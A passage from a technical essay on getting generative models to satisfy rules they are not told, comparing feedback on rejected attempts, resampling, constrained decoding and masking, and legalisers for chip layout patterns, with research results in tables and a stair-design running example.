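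When a check takes a tenth of a second, though, these obstacles are minor. A developer who wants to keep the designer ignorant of the rules can't rely on terse verdicts and would have to limit the number of submissions, or wipe the designer's memory between tasks as Drexler suggested. If a public office takes three weeks per verdict, eight verdicts take almost six months, and the delay itself protects the rules from being discovered.

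Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out how much different kinds of feedback can help. In one of their examples, a learner has to find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with n options for each. They derive a measure of how hard the learning problem is, up to constant factors, for four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback on a failed attempt | Difficulty | With 8 steps and 10 options each |
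|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | n^L | 100 million |
| Position of the first wrong step | n × L | 80 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 8 |
| All the correct steps | Constant | 1 |

Locating the first mistake reduces wasted search by far the most, and it reveals much less than correcting the mistake. A checker that points to the offending stair without giving the limit could therefore remove most of the wasted search in a problem like this one. The designer would still learn the limit eventually, and sooner than from pass-or-fail verdicts alone, because it would know which part of the design each rejection was about.

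The theory assumes that the learner interprets feedback correctly and rules out every hypothesis that contradicts it. Language models do neither reliably.

### Explanation against another try

If a model ignores the explanation, the developer might as well ask it the same question again. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches using GPT-4 and 100 problems from each of four families:

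- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- **Blocksworld:** plan how to restack a set of blocks.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** the same planning task in disguised wording.

A reliable program checked every answer. After a failure, GPT-4 saw its earlier attempts with a bare verdict, the first error or a list of all the errors, for up to 15 rounds. In the resampling condition it simply got the original prompt again, with no record of what it had tried. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

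| Problem | One attempt | Bare verdict | First error | All errors | 15 resamples | 25 resamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

In three of the four families, more detailed feedback made no clear difference. With 100 problems, gaps of a few points could easily be chance. Resampling 25 times scored higher than any kind of feedback, and each attempt used fewer tokens because the prompt didn't grow with every failure. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier.

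Blocksworld doesn't fit that conclusion well. In that domain, pointing out the first error raised success to 87%, compared with 60% for a verdict alone and 68% for 15 resamples. Those gaps are too large to be due to chance.

GPT-4 is an old model by now. More importantly, its prompt included the rule that connected points must have different colours, so it could have checked for matching points itself. A designer without the regulations may have only violation reports to learn them from.

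Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, come closer to that situation. One of their benchmarks tests whether models can apply specialist knowledge and grades each answer against a detailed rubric. They took the requirements that each first attempt had failed, and measured what share of them the best later attempt met. The results cover five models with 30 tasks each:

| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
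|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| A bare verdict | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model without the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model with the rubric | 73.8% |

A critique therefore helped only when it was based on the grader's criteria, in which case it doubled the number of repairs. On programming tasks, however, a bare verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 percentage points over independent attempts, apparently because the model could work out why its code had failed without a critique. The success rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash changed by at most 3.3 points.

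A flaw in the programming benchmarks put models in the position of a designer who doesn't know the regulations. In 15 of 100 tasks, the tests called a function whose name was not in the prompt. The name was arbitrary, so programming skill could not reveal it, any more than a simulation of walking could reveal Boise's riser limit. Yen and colleagues excluded these tasks from their main comparison, but they describe one in which the model received details of the failed test, including the name. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash pointed out the mismatch in its fourth attempt but kept the old name, and it failed all five times.

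Explanations can also help a model that has all the rules, if it can't easily check whether it has satisfied them. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 write short lists of steering rules for a simulated robot moving around a grid. A verification program calculated whether the robot would meet probability limits, such as a 70% chance of avoiding a moving obstacle. Its reports included the measured probability, the required one, the situations where failure was most likely and the steering rule responsible.

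With about 56 model calls for each method, the lists written with feedback passed on 91.3% of new random grids, compared with 77.0% for independent restarts. A single attempt passed on 76.2%, so restarting added less than one percentage point. Arya and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on deterministic tasks, where resampling did as well as feedback. A likely reason is that a model can check a colouring by inspecting it but can't calculate a collision probability as easily.

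Results from two other 2026 studies also favour detailed feedback. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, which covers planning for systems with several physical components, the version with simplified feedback had the second-lowest success rate of the four tested. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* reports that a DeepSeek model repaired substantially more failed mathematical proofs when it also received an explanation of the error from a model trained to write such explanations.

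All of these gains are smaller than they could be, because models often don't act on the feedback they receive. Yen and colleagues used a language model to classify 842 revisions and found that 22% addressed none of the feedback and only 44% addressed all of it. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its programming revisions. Other revisions fixed every reported problem but failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met.

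*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the repetition, at least in small models. All six models tested became more likely to repeat a failed call to a software tool once the transcript contained the call and its error message. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the transcript, and the error message made little difference. Leaving rejected designs out of the prompt might therefore help, but a designer that has to repair a large layout needs to see it.

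In these experiments, explaining a rejection helped more than resampling when the explanation contained something the model couldn't work out alone, either an unstated requirement or a difficult calculation. Most regulatory limits are unstated requirements for a designer that has never seen them, so violation reports should help it more than they helped GPT-4 with graph colouring. But none of the experiments tested a designer that didn't know building codes or chip rules.

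### Knowing which rule is broken

*AGENTDRC* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on real violation reports from chip design. A typical report gives the broken rule, its limit and the location of the fault. For example, one report cites a rule requiring at least 20 nm between the corners of two shapes on the first metal layer, and gives the coordinates where they are too close. The agents can look up nearby shapes, move a cell, change or add a shape, and run the design-rule check again. A repair counts as a success only if the final layout has no violations.

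On easy tasks, such as widening a wire that is too narrow, the repair is almost obvious from the report. A single agent based on GPT5-mini fixed 94.3% of these in one attempt, and had a 99.2% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The hard tasks were violations that OpenROAD, an open-source layout program, couldn't fix automatically. The same agent fixed 18.3% of those in one attempt.

Liu and colleagues' own system, AgentDRC, divides the work among four agents. The first proposes a change, and the second picks out the few surrounding shapes that matter. The third converts their coordinates into distances and directions. The fourth reviews whether the change goes the right way, goes far enough and avoids new conflicts, and corrects it if necessary. Liu and colleagues compared this system with the single agent and with a simpler team in which one agent plans and another acts. The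 table gives the success rates on the hard tasks, first for one attempt (pass@1) and then for at least one success in five (pass@5):

| System | GPT5-mini | Gemini 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 18.3% / 41.9% | 10.0% / 32.0% | 11.7% / 34.5% |
| Planner and actor | 6.5% / 25.3% | 9.6% / 20.8% | 5.7% / 26.3% |
| AgentDRC | 30.4% / 55.7% | 14.8% / 41.3% | 17.4% / 43.1% |

AgentDRC did best with every model, but the benchmark is small, with only 23 hard tasks judging by the averages. The best system's results on the three classes of hard task average about 27% and 53%, slightly below the paper's headline figures of 30.4% and 55.7%. All three models are well behind the current best, so newer ones would probably score higher.

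The agents received located reports throughout, so the results don't show how they would have done with bare verdicts. But even an agent that knows which rule is broken can still have most of the repair to work out. In one hard task, two metal shapes are too close at their corners. Moving one shape alone would fix the spacing but break another rule, which requires the metal to enclose the vertical connection beneath it, so the agent has to move the whole connection. The original report doesn't mention the enclosure rule because the layout hasn't broken it yet. An agent that doesn't already know such rules discovers them only when its repairs fail.

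In the third class of hard tasks, the report names a rule that isn't the root of the problem. One report flags two vertical connections for being less than 27 nm apart. That limit applies because only one of them has a small metal cap. Moving them apart would cause new violations elsewhere, but extending the cap makes the rule stop applying. To find this repair, the agent has to know when the rule applies as well as the distance it requires. AgentDRC with GPT5-mini solved only 6.7% of these tasks on a single attempt. The Gemini version solved 33.3%, but there seem to have been only three such tasks.

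Success also depended heavily on how the system presented the layout. When AgentDRC with Gemini 2.0 received the surrounding shapes as a flat list of coordinates, it succeeded on 4.3% of single attempts. Grouping the same kind of information by distance from the fault raised this to 17.4%. More context could hurt, as when increasing the number of neighbouring shapes from four to ten cut GPT5-mini's single-attempt success from 30.4% to 24.3%. None of these changes altered the rules in the violation reports, so much of the difficulty must lie in the geometry.

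Extra runs are cheap, at about 4 to 9 cents each, but they help less than they would if each run's success were independent of the others. With an independent 30.4% chance of success per run, at least one of five runs would succeed 84% of the time, but AgentDRC's rate was 55.7%. Within a run, rounds after the sixth brought little improvement. According to Liu and colleagues, agents that started in the right direction usually finished within six rounds, and those that started in the wrong one rarely recovered.

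## Constrained decoding and output masking

An AgentDRC agent starts work after the checker has found a fault. A mask prevents the fault by blocking illegal options, so the designer doesn't have to know that a rule exists.

For language models, the usual name for this is constrained decoding. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the basic loop that a masking program adds:

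1. The program reads the text so far and works out which tokens could legally come next. For simple rules it can use an automaton, a machine that changes state with each character and has a list of permitted characters for every state. Nested text such as computer code needs a parser.
2. It sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.
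4. It draws one token at random from the new probabilities and adds it to the text.

Suppose a stair designer is filling in the rise in millimetres, one digit per token, and the mask allows 150 to 220. The designer does not know the limits. It gives the first digit a 50% chance of being 1, 40% of being 2 and 10% of being 3. After that, it treats all ten digits as equally likely.

1. **First digit:** Every number from 300 up is illegal, so the mask removes the 3. The chances of 1 and 2 rise to 55.6% and 44.4%. The program draws a 2.
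2. **Second digit:** Only 0, 1 and 2 can still lead to a legal number, so each goes from 10% to 33.3%. The program draws another 2.
3. **Third digit:** The numbers from 221 to 229 are all too tall, so 0 gets 100%. The designer has written 220.

Without the mask, this designer would write a legal rise only 33.4% of the time, so it would need three attempts on average instead of one.

### Crowding at the limit

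The forced third digit has a side effect. If a checker simply threw away the illegal rises, 220 would make up 1.2% of the accepted ones. With the mask, it makes up 14.8%:

| Rise | No mask | Rejection | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value from 150 to 199 mm | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Each value from 200 to 219 mm | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 220 mm | 0.4% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| All illegal values together | 66.6% | 0% | 0% |

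To see why, let m(x) be the probability that the unmasked designer writes the complete design x, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the legal tokens at step t. The mask divides by Zₜ at every step, so it produces a legal design x with probability

m(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Rejection divides the probability m(x) of every legal design by the same acceptance rate p, so the proportions between legal designs stay as the designer had them. Masking divides by a number that depends on the path. For 220 it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.027, but for 180 it is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45. Masking therefore makes 220 about 37 times as likely as before and 180 only 2.2 times as likely, whereas rejection triples the probability of both.

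To get the right proportions, a program would have to weight each token's probability by the chance that the designer would finish legally from there without a mask. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this chance expected future grammaticality. In the example it is 50% after a 1 and 21% after a 2, so the first digit should be 1 about three-quarters of the time. A mask treats both chances as 100%. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking gives the right proportions at a given step only if every legal token has the same chance of a legal finish.

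Masking can greatly change the proportions in which a model produces valid outputs. Park and colleagues asked a model for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then added a mask that allowed only five-digit strings, of which 00000 was the only one starting with 0. The model started with 0 half the time and then had to produce 00000, and only 30% of its strings ended in 1. Nie and colleagues measured the change in proportions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It was between 0.17 and 0.68 for small sets of structured records, and 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets.

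This is a loss for a designer that knows engineering but not the regulations. A 220 mm step is legal, but it is the tallest allowed, and the designer may have had good reasons to prefer a lower one.

### What the corrections cost

Rejection gives the right proportions but requires the 1/p attempts that masking avoids. Calculating each token's chance of a legal finish isn't practical in general either. Nie and colleagues prove that this calculation is #P-hard for context-free grammars, which describe most programming syntax. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

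Park and colleagues' correction, ASAp, starts with plain masking and learns from its own samples. Once it has generated 220, it has recorded how much probability the mask removed after 2 and after 22. From these amounts it estimates a 21% chance of a legal finish after a 2, which is exactly right. One more sample, starting with 1, corrects all the proportions in this small example.

Longer outputs have far too many possible beginnings for that. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ASAp to draw 100 samples for each of 14 small grammars. On 11 of them it was still further from the right proportions than plain masking, and it took 16.6 seconds per sample instead of 3.0. A single sample took about 84 minutes with a full grammar for database queries.

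Özgü and colleagues' own method, SHIM, trains a small separate model to predict, from the parser's state and the candidate token, the chance that the finished output will be legal. The model is trained on 1,000 unmasked outputs, each labeled legal or illegal. The faster of SHIM's two full versions took 2.5 seconds per sample and matched or beat plain masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. SHIM does not change the language model, which is the designer here, so only the small model learns about legality.

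Another family of corrections keeps several drafts going at once. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed this approach for language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it further. Their program repeats three steps:

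1. **Extend:** Add a token or a line to each draft, with the mask on.
2. **Reweight:** Multiply each draft's weight by Zₜ, the share of probability that was legal at that step. A draft that has reached 22 loses nine-tenths of its weight at the next digit.
3. **Resample:** Copy the drafts with high weights and drop those with low ones.

The second step can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as a simulation. Loula and colleagues used ten drafts and scored the results from 0 to 1:

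| Task | No mask | Mask only | Ten drafts, with slow checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal statements of a planning goal | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

In the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from the slow checks, and correcting the distortion added little. The checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model also had to write ten drafts instead of one. *GrammarRL* (2026) avoids repeating this work for each output by training the model to work well with its mask, which changes the designer.

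### Speed and coverage

Most masks in commercial use enforce a schema, a file that lists the fields of a data record and the values each may take. For example, one line might require "rise" to be a whole number from 150 to 220. Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 real schemas and used them to compare six masking systems.

Masking can make generation faster or slower, depending on the program. An unmasked Llama model took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token in the main tests. With the masking program Guidance it took 6 to 9, because Guidance doesn't run the model when only one continuation is legal, as after 22 in the stair example. With two other programs it took between 27 and 47 milliseconds. One of those, Outlines, also took 3 to 8 seconds to prepare each schema.

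Coverage was a bigger problem. The table gives the percentage of schemas for which a system produced a compliant record:

| Schemas | No mask | Guidance | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to software functions | 90 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 89 |
| General, 30–100 fields | 38 | 69 | 52 | 29 | 12 |
| General, 100–500 fields | 13 | 41 | 28 | 3 | 9 |

OpenAI's low figures come mainly from caution. Its service refused most of the complex schemas, but on the hardest set it complied with every schema it accepted. (It also used its own model, while the other columns used a very small Llama model.)

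A mask that is too loose lets illegal designs through, so the developer still needs a final check. XGrammar was too loose in 38 of the 45 categories of an official test suite, and Guidance was too loose in one. A mask that is too strict blocks legal designs, which may be the worse error in practice because it produces no rejections and the developer may never find out about it.

These measurements date from January 2025, and the software has improved since then. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, for example, made the preparation step almost 18 times faster than in existing methods. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), a newer evaluation, scores whether the values in a record are right as well as whether the record fits its schema. A mask can keep a rise between 150 and 220 mm, but it can't ensure that the stair reaches the next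 floor unless somebody has written that in as well.

### Masking rules that link distant parts

A programming language's type rules resemble a building code more than a schema does, because whether a line is legal can depend on something far above it. For instance, a program may not give a number to a function that expects text. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that type errors caused 94% of the compilation failures of six models writing TypeScript, while syntax errors, which earlier masks could prevent, caused only 6%.

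Their mask cut compilation failures by more than half when models wrote new programs or translated existing ones. On one set of 636 attempts, failures fell from 103 to 44 for the smallest model and from 17 to 2 for one of the largest. The share of programs that worked rose much less, by about 3.5% to 5% in relative terms.

A mask has to check whether an unfinished program can still become a legal one, but an ordinary compiler checks only finished programs. Mündler and colleagues therefore had to write a new program for this, which has 11,249 lines of code and covers only part of the language.

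It also generates and tests one token at a time, drawing again if the test fails, whereas the basic loop tests the whole vocabulary before each token. A rejection adds little computation because the model doesn't have to run again. In a test with the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. Across all models, the typical extra running time was 39% on one benchmark and 52% on the other. Testing the whole vocabulary at every step exceeded a five-minute limit on every task.

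The 99.4% figure depends on models that had been trained on plenty of TypeScript. The mask would block a rule-blind designer's choices much more often, each time pushing it towards an option to which it had given a lower probability. That can lead to failure even when the model knows the language. In one case, the mask stopped CodeLlama from using a sorting function that didn't exist for that type of data. The model took a legal alternative and then wrote an endless chain of conversions, so the program still didn't compile.

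### Does masking make models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict output formats can lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, though they can help with classification. *CRANE* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation, which is that a model has nowhere to write out its working if the mask allows only a final answer. Adding rules that leave room for working solves this and improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

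In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the 2024 result on behalf of .txt, which sells software for structured output. Geng and colleagues report that he attributed the result to poor prompts and badly designed schemas. They ran three reasoning tasks with his prompts, and every masking program they tried did at least as well as no mask. One of these programs, Guidance, scored 3 to 4 points higher than no mask on each task.

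In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from that of enforcing it with a mask. Across six open models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy from the request alone, but some masks greatly reduced the accuracy of one of them, GPT-5.4 nano. Its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points when a mask enforced the XML format, compared with 3 points when the prompt only asked for it.

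In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that a mask can't reduce the chance of the correct answer if it allows that answer and the prompt and the model's working stay the same. In their experiments, masks that ruled out impossible answers helped more consistently than masks that enforced only a format. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the mask allowed only four-letter answers.

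This proof is compatible with the distortion. Masking divides the probability of each legal answer by numbers no greater than 1, so none becomes less likely, but some gain much more than others. Masking increases the probability of a 180 mm rise from 0.5% to 1.1%, while rejection would increase it to 1.5%. If 180 mm is the best answer, masking is more likely to produce it than a single unmasked attempt, but less likely than repeated attempts with a checker.

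For ordinary models, the evidence now favours Nguyen and colleagues' position, provided that the mask leaves the model room to write out its working. The evidence is less informative about rule-blind designers, because in nearly all of these comparisons the prompt described the format that the mask enforced. Lee and colleagues left out the combination of a mask and a prompt without format guidance because it produced incoherent text. A limit on one number is a much milder constraint than an unexpected file format, so a stair designer would probably cope, but a designer facing hundreds of unexplained limits might not.

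### Masking actions

Masking also works for designers that act instead of writing. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A mask sets the probabilities of invalid actions to zero before the program chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared this with the common alternative of penalizing each invalid action. Masking kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, while programs trained with penalties sometimes had difficulty obtaining even their first reward.

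Chip designers use masks when deciding where to put the large blocks of a circuit. *MaskPlace* (2022) divides the chip into a grid of 224 by 224 positions and places one block at a time. Before each placement, a program marks every position where the next block would fit without overlapping another. The designer chooses among those, so overlaps can't occur.

In MaskPlace, however, the neural network also receives the mask as input, which indicates which positions are illegal but not why. The stair designer receives only the digit that comes out. A developer who wants to keep the rules out of the designer should therefore apply the mask after the designer has computed its probabilities, and leave the mask out of its input.

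### Which rules a mask can enforce

Masking requires checking the rules while the design is still incomplete. This is easy when later additions can't fix a violation. A step that is too tall stays too tall, and two overlapping blocks will still overlap when the chip is finished. But every floor plan fails a rule requiring two exits until the designer draws the second one. For rules like this, the check has to be whether a legal completion still exists.

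| Rule | When the answer is available | Can a mask enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 150 to 220 mm | While the designer writes the number | Yes |
| Slope of at most 42 degrees | Once the rise is fixed | Yes, by restricting the going |
| No overlapping blocks | Before each placement | Yes |
| Metal covers at most a set share of an area | When the running total reaches the cap | Yes |
| Maximum distance to an exit | Once the exits and corridors are fixed | Only if the designer draws those first |
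| Maximum energy use | After a simulation of the whole building | Mostly not |
| "Adequate" provision | After somebody has judged the design | No |

Even if a mask can enforce each rule separately, the rules together may leave no legal option. Suppose the designer draws a stairwell 2,600 mm long and then has to fit a straight stair that climbs 2,600 mm. The rise limit requires at least 12 steps. With 12 steps, the slope limit requires a going of about 241 mm, so the 11 treads below the upper floor need about 2,650 mm. More steps would need more length. The mask therefore rules out every value for the going, and the designer has to go back, lengthen the stairwell and adjust anything it has drawn next to it.

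A better mask would have blocked the stairwell from the start, but it would need a rule about minimum stairwell lengths. The English guidance doesn't state one, so somebody would have to derive it from the limits on rise and slope. Mündler and colleagues' software does this kind of reasoning for types, so that every step it allows can still lead to a legal program. A whole building code would require far more such reasoning.

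Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) point out in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* that working out the mask can be the most computationally demanding step. Their example is building design, where each refinement of a plan may need extensive simulation to show whether it is permissible. Loula and colleagues' method partly addresses this problem, because it can run slow checks at milestones, such as the end of each floor, and drop the worst drafts there. A legaliser adjusts a finished proposal, so it does not need to check partial designs.

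### Who writes the mask

Masking avoids rejected attempts but not the cost F of putting the rules into usable form, because someone has to write them into the mask. F may even be higher than for a prompt, which can include a paragraph of a building code as written, because a mask needs that paragraph translated into formal constraints. The developer can't always reuse the checker's software for this, as the compiler example shows. Masks require the least work for limits on single values, where one line of a schema can serve both the mask and the final check.

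The masking program can also learn the rules from the checker. Reboul and colleagues study a case where each attempt returns an exact score whose sign shows whether the action was valid. If the score is a weighted sum of d known features, a program that never repeats an avoidable mistake makes at most d mistakes.

The upper limit on twice the rise plus the going is a rule of this type. Its score has three unknowns: a weight for the rise, a weight for the going and a constant. The program can calculate all three from the exact scores of three suitably different stairs, and can then mask every stair that breaks the limit, although the designer still has no record of the rule. This method needs a very informative checker and a rule with a simple form, and few building regulations come with both.

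### What the designer can work out from its own output

A frozen designer, whose internal settings no longer change, can't permanently store what it learns. But a language model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so anything in the current session can influence its next design.

A masked designer never sees a rejection, but it does see the results of the mask, which can reveal a lot about the limit. Without a mask, about 42% of the rises in the example would be above 220 mm. If none of the ten stairs in a session has a rise above 220 mm, the odds against this happening by chance are more than 200 to 1. With the mask, about three stairs in 20 would have a rise of exactly 220 mm, which strongly hints at where the limit is. A correction such as ASAp would remove the crowding at 220 mm, but there would still be no taller rises.

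A designer could also test the mask deliberately. If it put nearly all its probability on writing 229, the output would be 220, because 0 is the only legal digit after 22. One such attempt could reveal a limit that took six verdicts to find by bisection, but the designer would have to guess the first two digits correctly.

None of the masking experiments above tested whether language models make such inferences. To do so, a model would need a fairly accurate idea of what it would have written without the mask, and it may simply accept an unexpected digit and carry on. Copying is a more likely route to compliance. The small models in *Feedback That Backfires* tended to repeat failed calls that were in their transcript, and a transcript full of legal stairs could similarly lead a model to design more legal stairs without having worked out any limit.

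Starting a new session for each design would prevent most of this, but not all of it, because a large building may have dozens of stairs, and the designer can see the first ones while it draws the rest.

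## Chip layout patterns: acceptance rates measured with and without the rules

Researchers who generate small pieces of chip layout, called layout patterns, have measured how often their designs meet the rules with and without a legaliser, which corrects finished designs. Each pattern shows the metal shapes in a square about two thousandths of a millimetre across. Engineers use large libraries of patterns to test manufacturing steps and to find shapes that tend to print badly. Researchers generate artificial patterns because few real layouts exist while a factory is still developing a process.

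In the standard comparison, a pattern is legal if it satisfies three rules. Neighbouring shapes must be far enough apart, each shape must be wide enough, and its area must fall within a permitted range. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffPattern-Flex*, compared methods by the number of legal patterns in every 100,000 generated. The table also gives the average number of attempts, 1/p:

| Method | Legal patterns per 100,000 | Attempts per legal pattern | Diversity of legal patterns |
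|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 19 | 5,263 | 3.8 |
| Variational autoencoder | 2,126 | 47 | 10.0 |
| Plain autoencoder, learned correction | 3,740 | 27 | 5.8 |
| Recombined pieces of real layouts | 24,474 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| Variational autoencoder, learned correction | 84,510 | 1.18 | 9.9 |
| Transformer | 89,726 | 1.11 | 10.5 |
| Diffusion model with legaliser | 100,000 | 1 | 11.7 |

The last column measures how widely the patterns vary in complexity, and real layouts score 10.8. This measure matters because a designer that copied its training examples would pass every time.

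Wang and colleagues ran only the recombination method and their own system. The figures in the other five rows originally come from *Layout Pattern Generation and Legalization with Generative Learning Models* (Zhang, Shiely and Young) and *LayouTransformer* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022). *DiffPattern* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which presents the first version of the system, repeats the figures from those two papers. Small differences between rows may therefore come from differences between experiments.

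An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a layout into a list of numbers and reconstructs it. Changing the numbers slightly produces a new layout. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a version of the plain autoencoder that gets its distances from equations based on the design rules. The baseline apparently lacked those equations, so its 19 legal patterns are little evidence of how the version with equations performs.

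The variational autoencoder of Zhang and colleagues handles random changes better, but its output is blurry, and blurred edges break rules. They thought filtering out the failures would be inefficient, so they trained a second network to turn blurry reconstructions back into the original layouts. They did not give this network a spacing limit, yet it cut the average number of attempts needed from 47 to 1.18 with almost no loss of diversity. Most of the rejections must have come from poor drawing, which a designer can fix without knowing the limits.

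The recombination method cuts real patterns into quarters, flips and rotates them, and joins four at random. Because each quarter comes from a real layout, most violations presumably occur where the quarters meet. The transformer generates each shape as a starting corner, then a series of directions and lengths, much as a language model generates a sentence.

### How the legaliser works

DiffPattern and DiffPattern-Flex split a layout into two parts. Grid lines along the edges of the shapes divide the pattern into cells. The topology records which cells contain metal, and two lists give the distances between neighbouring lines. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, generates only the topology. The legaliser then looks for distances that meet five conditions:

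- Every distance is greater than zero.
- The distances in each direction add up to the full width or height of the pattern.
- The distances across each gap add up to at least the minimum spacing.
- The distances across each shape add up to at least the minimum width.
- The area of each shape, found by adding up the areas of its cells, lies within the permitted range.

Suppose a pattern is 100 nm wide and its topology has two vertical wires, so the columns run gap, wire, gap, wire, gap. The wires must be at least 20 nm wide and 30 nm apart. The legaliser could set the column widths to 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 nm. If the factory raises the minimum spacing to 50 nm, the same topology still works with widths of 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 nm. With a minimum spacing of 70 nm it has no solution, because the wires and the gap between them would need at least 110 nm.

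Most topologies in the standard comparison have many solutions. In the 2023 experiments, Wang and colleagues found 100 legal sets of distances for each of 100,000 topologies. The perfect score excludes a few failures, because a filter first discards topologies with invalid shapes, less than 0.1% of the total.

Generating a topology took 0.544 seconds on one graphics card, or 0.065 seconds when the model removed noise ten steps at a time. Finding the distances took 0.269 seconds from a random starting point, or 0.108 seconds when the program first solved four smaller blocks and started from their solutions. At the faster settings, a legal pattern therefore took about 0.17 seconds.

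Using a legaliser isn't always faster than rejecting illegal patterns. If a designer without a legaliser could generate complete patterns in 0.065 seconds, and checking them took no time, rejection would be faster whenever more than 38% of the patterns passed. The transformer's acceptance rate is 90%. When there are only three simple rules and the designer has thousands of legal examples to learn from, a legaliser may save no time.

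Keeping the rules separate from the diffusion model makes them much easier to change. Wang and colleagues produced legal layouts from one topology under different sets of rules without retraining the model. They show example layouts but don't give an acceptance rate under the new rules. A transformer that had learned the old limits would probably need new training layouts.

### What the networks had already seen

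None of these networks was completely blind to the design rules, because they all learned from real, legal layouts. The main dataset consists of tiles cut from a layout in a 2014 chip-design contest. Wen and colleagues state that their transformer implicitly learns the design rules from its training examples. Those examples include every length, so a network can learn the minimum spacing from the smallest gaps in them.

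The diffusion model learns from topologies alone, without the lists of distances. It therefore has much less opportunity to learn a limit in nanometres and is closer to rule-blind than the transformer, even though the complete system has the rules. However, DiffPattern-Flex also trains it on altered topologies, such as mirrored or joined ones, and keeps only those that the legaliser can solve, so the legaliser influences what the model learns.

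The table also doesn't isolate the effect of supplying the rules. The diffusion model can't produce a complete layout without the legaliser, so it has no acceptance rate of its own to compare with the 100%.

### Larger patterns

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ChatPattern*, tested what happens when patterns get bigger. They compared joining separate DiffPattern tiles with a method that extends a pattern piece by piece, taking the neighbouring shapes into account. A legaliser set the distances in both cases, and Wang and colleagues didn't filter out bad topologies first. The table gives the percentage of legal patterns for two layers of the contest layout, which differ in style:

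| Topology size in cells | Layer 10001, joined | Layer 10001, extended | Layer 10003, joined | Layer 10003, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 (one tile) | 99.97 | 99.97 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| 256 × 256 | 57.78 | 87.36 | 93.69 | 99.78 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.29 | 36.42 | 40.83 | 98.86 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.00 | 1.19 | 0.64 | 94.96 |

On the first layer, a method that needs one attempt per small pattern needs about 84 attempts for a pattern eight times as wide and high. The legaliser has the same rules throughout, but it can't make a topology legal if it finds no legal distances for it.

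The acceptance rate falls more steeply than it would if each seam failed independently. Four joined tiles have four internal seams and 16 tiles have 24, so independent failures would reduce the first layer's rate from 57.78% to about 4%. The measured rate is 0.29%. A likely reason is that the grid lines run across the whole pattern, so each distance has to suit every shape along its row or column.

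ChatPattern's legaliser can report where legalisation fails. In one example, a pattern failed twice in the same region, so a language-model agent had the diffusion model redraw only that region. Wang and colleagues switched this feature off for the comparison, so the table doesn't show how much it helps.

### A real factory's rules

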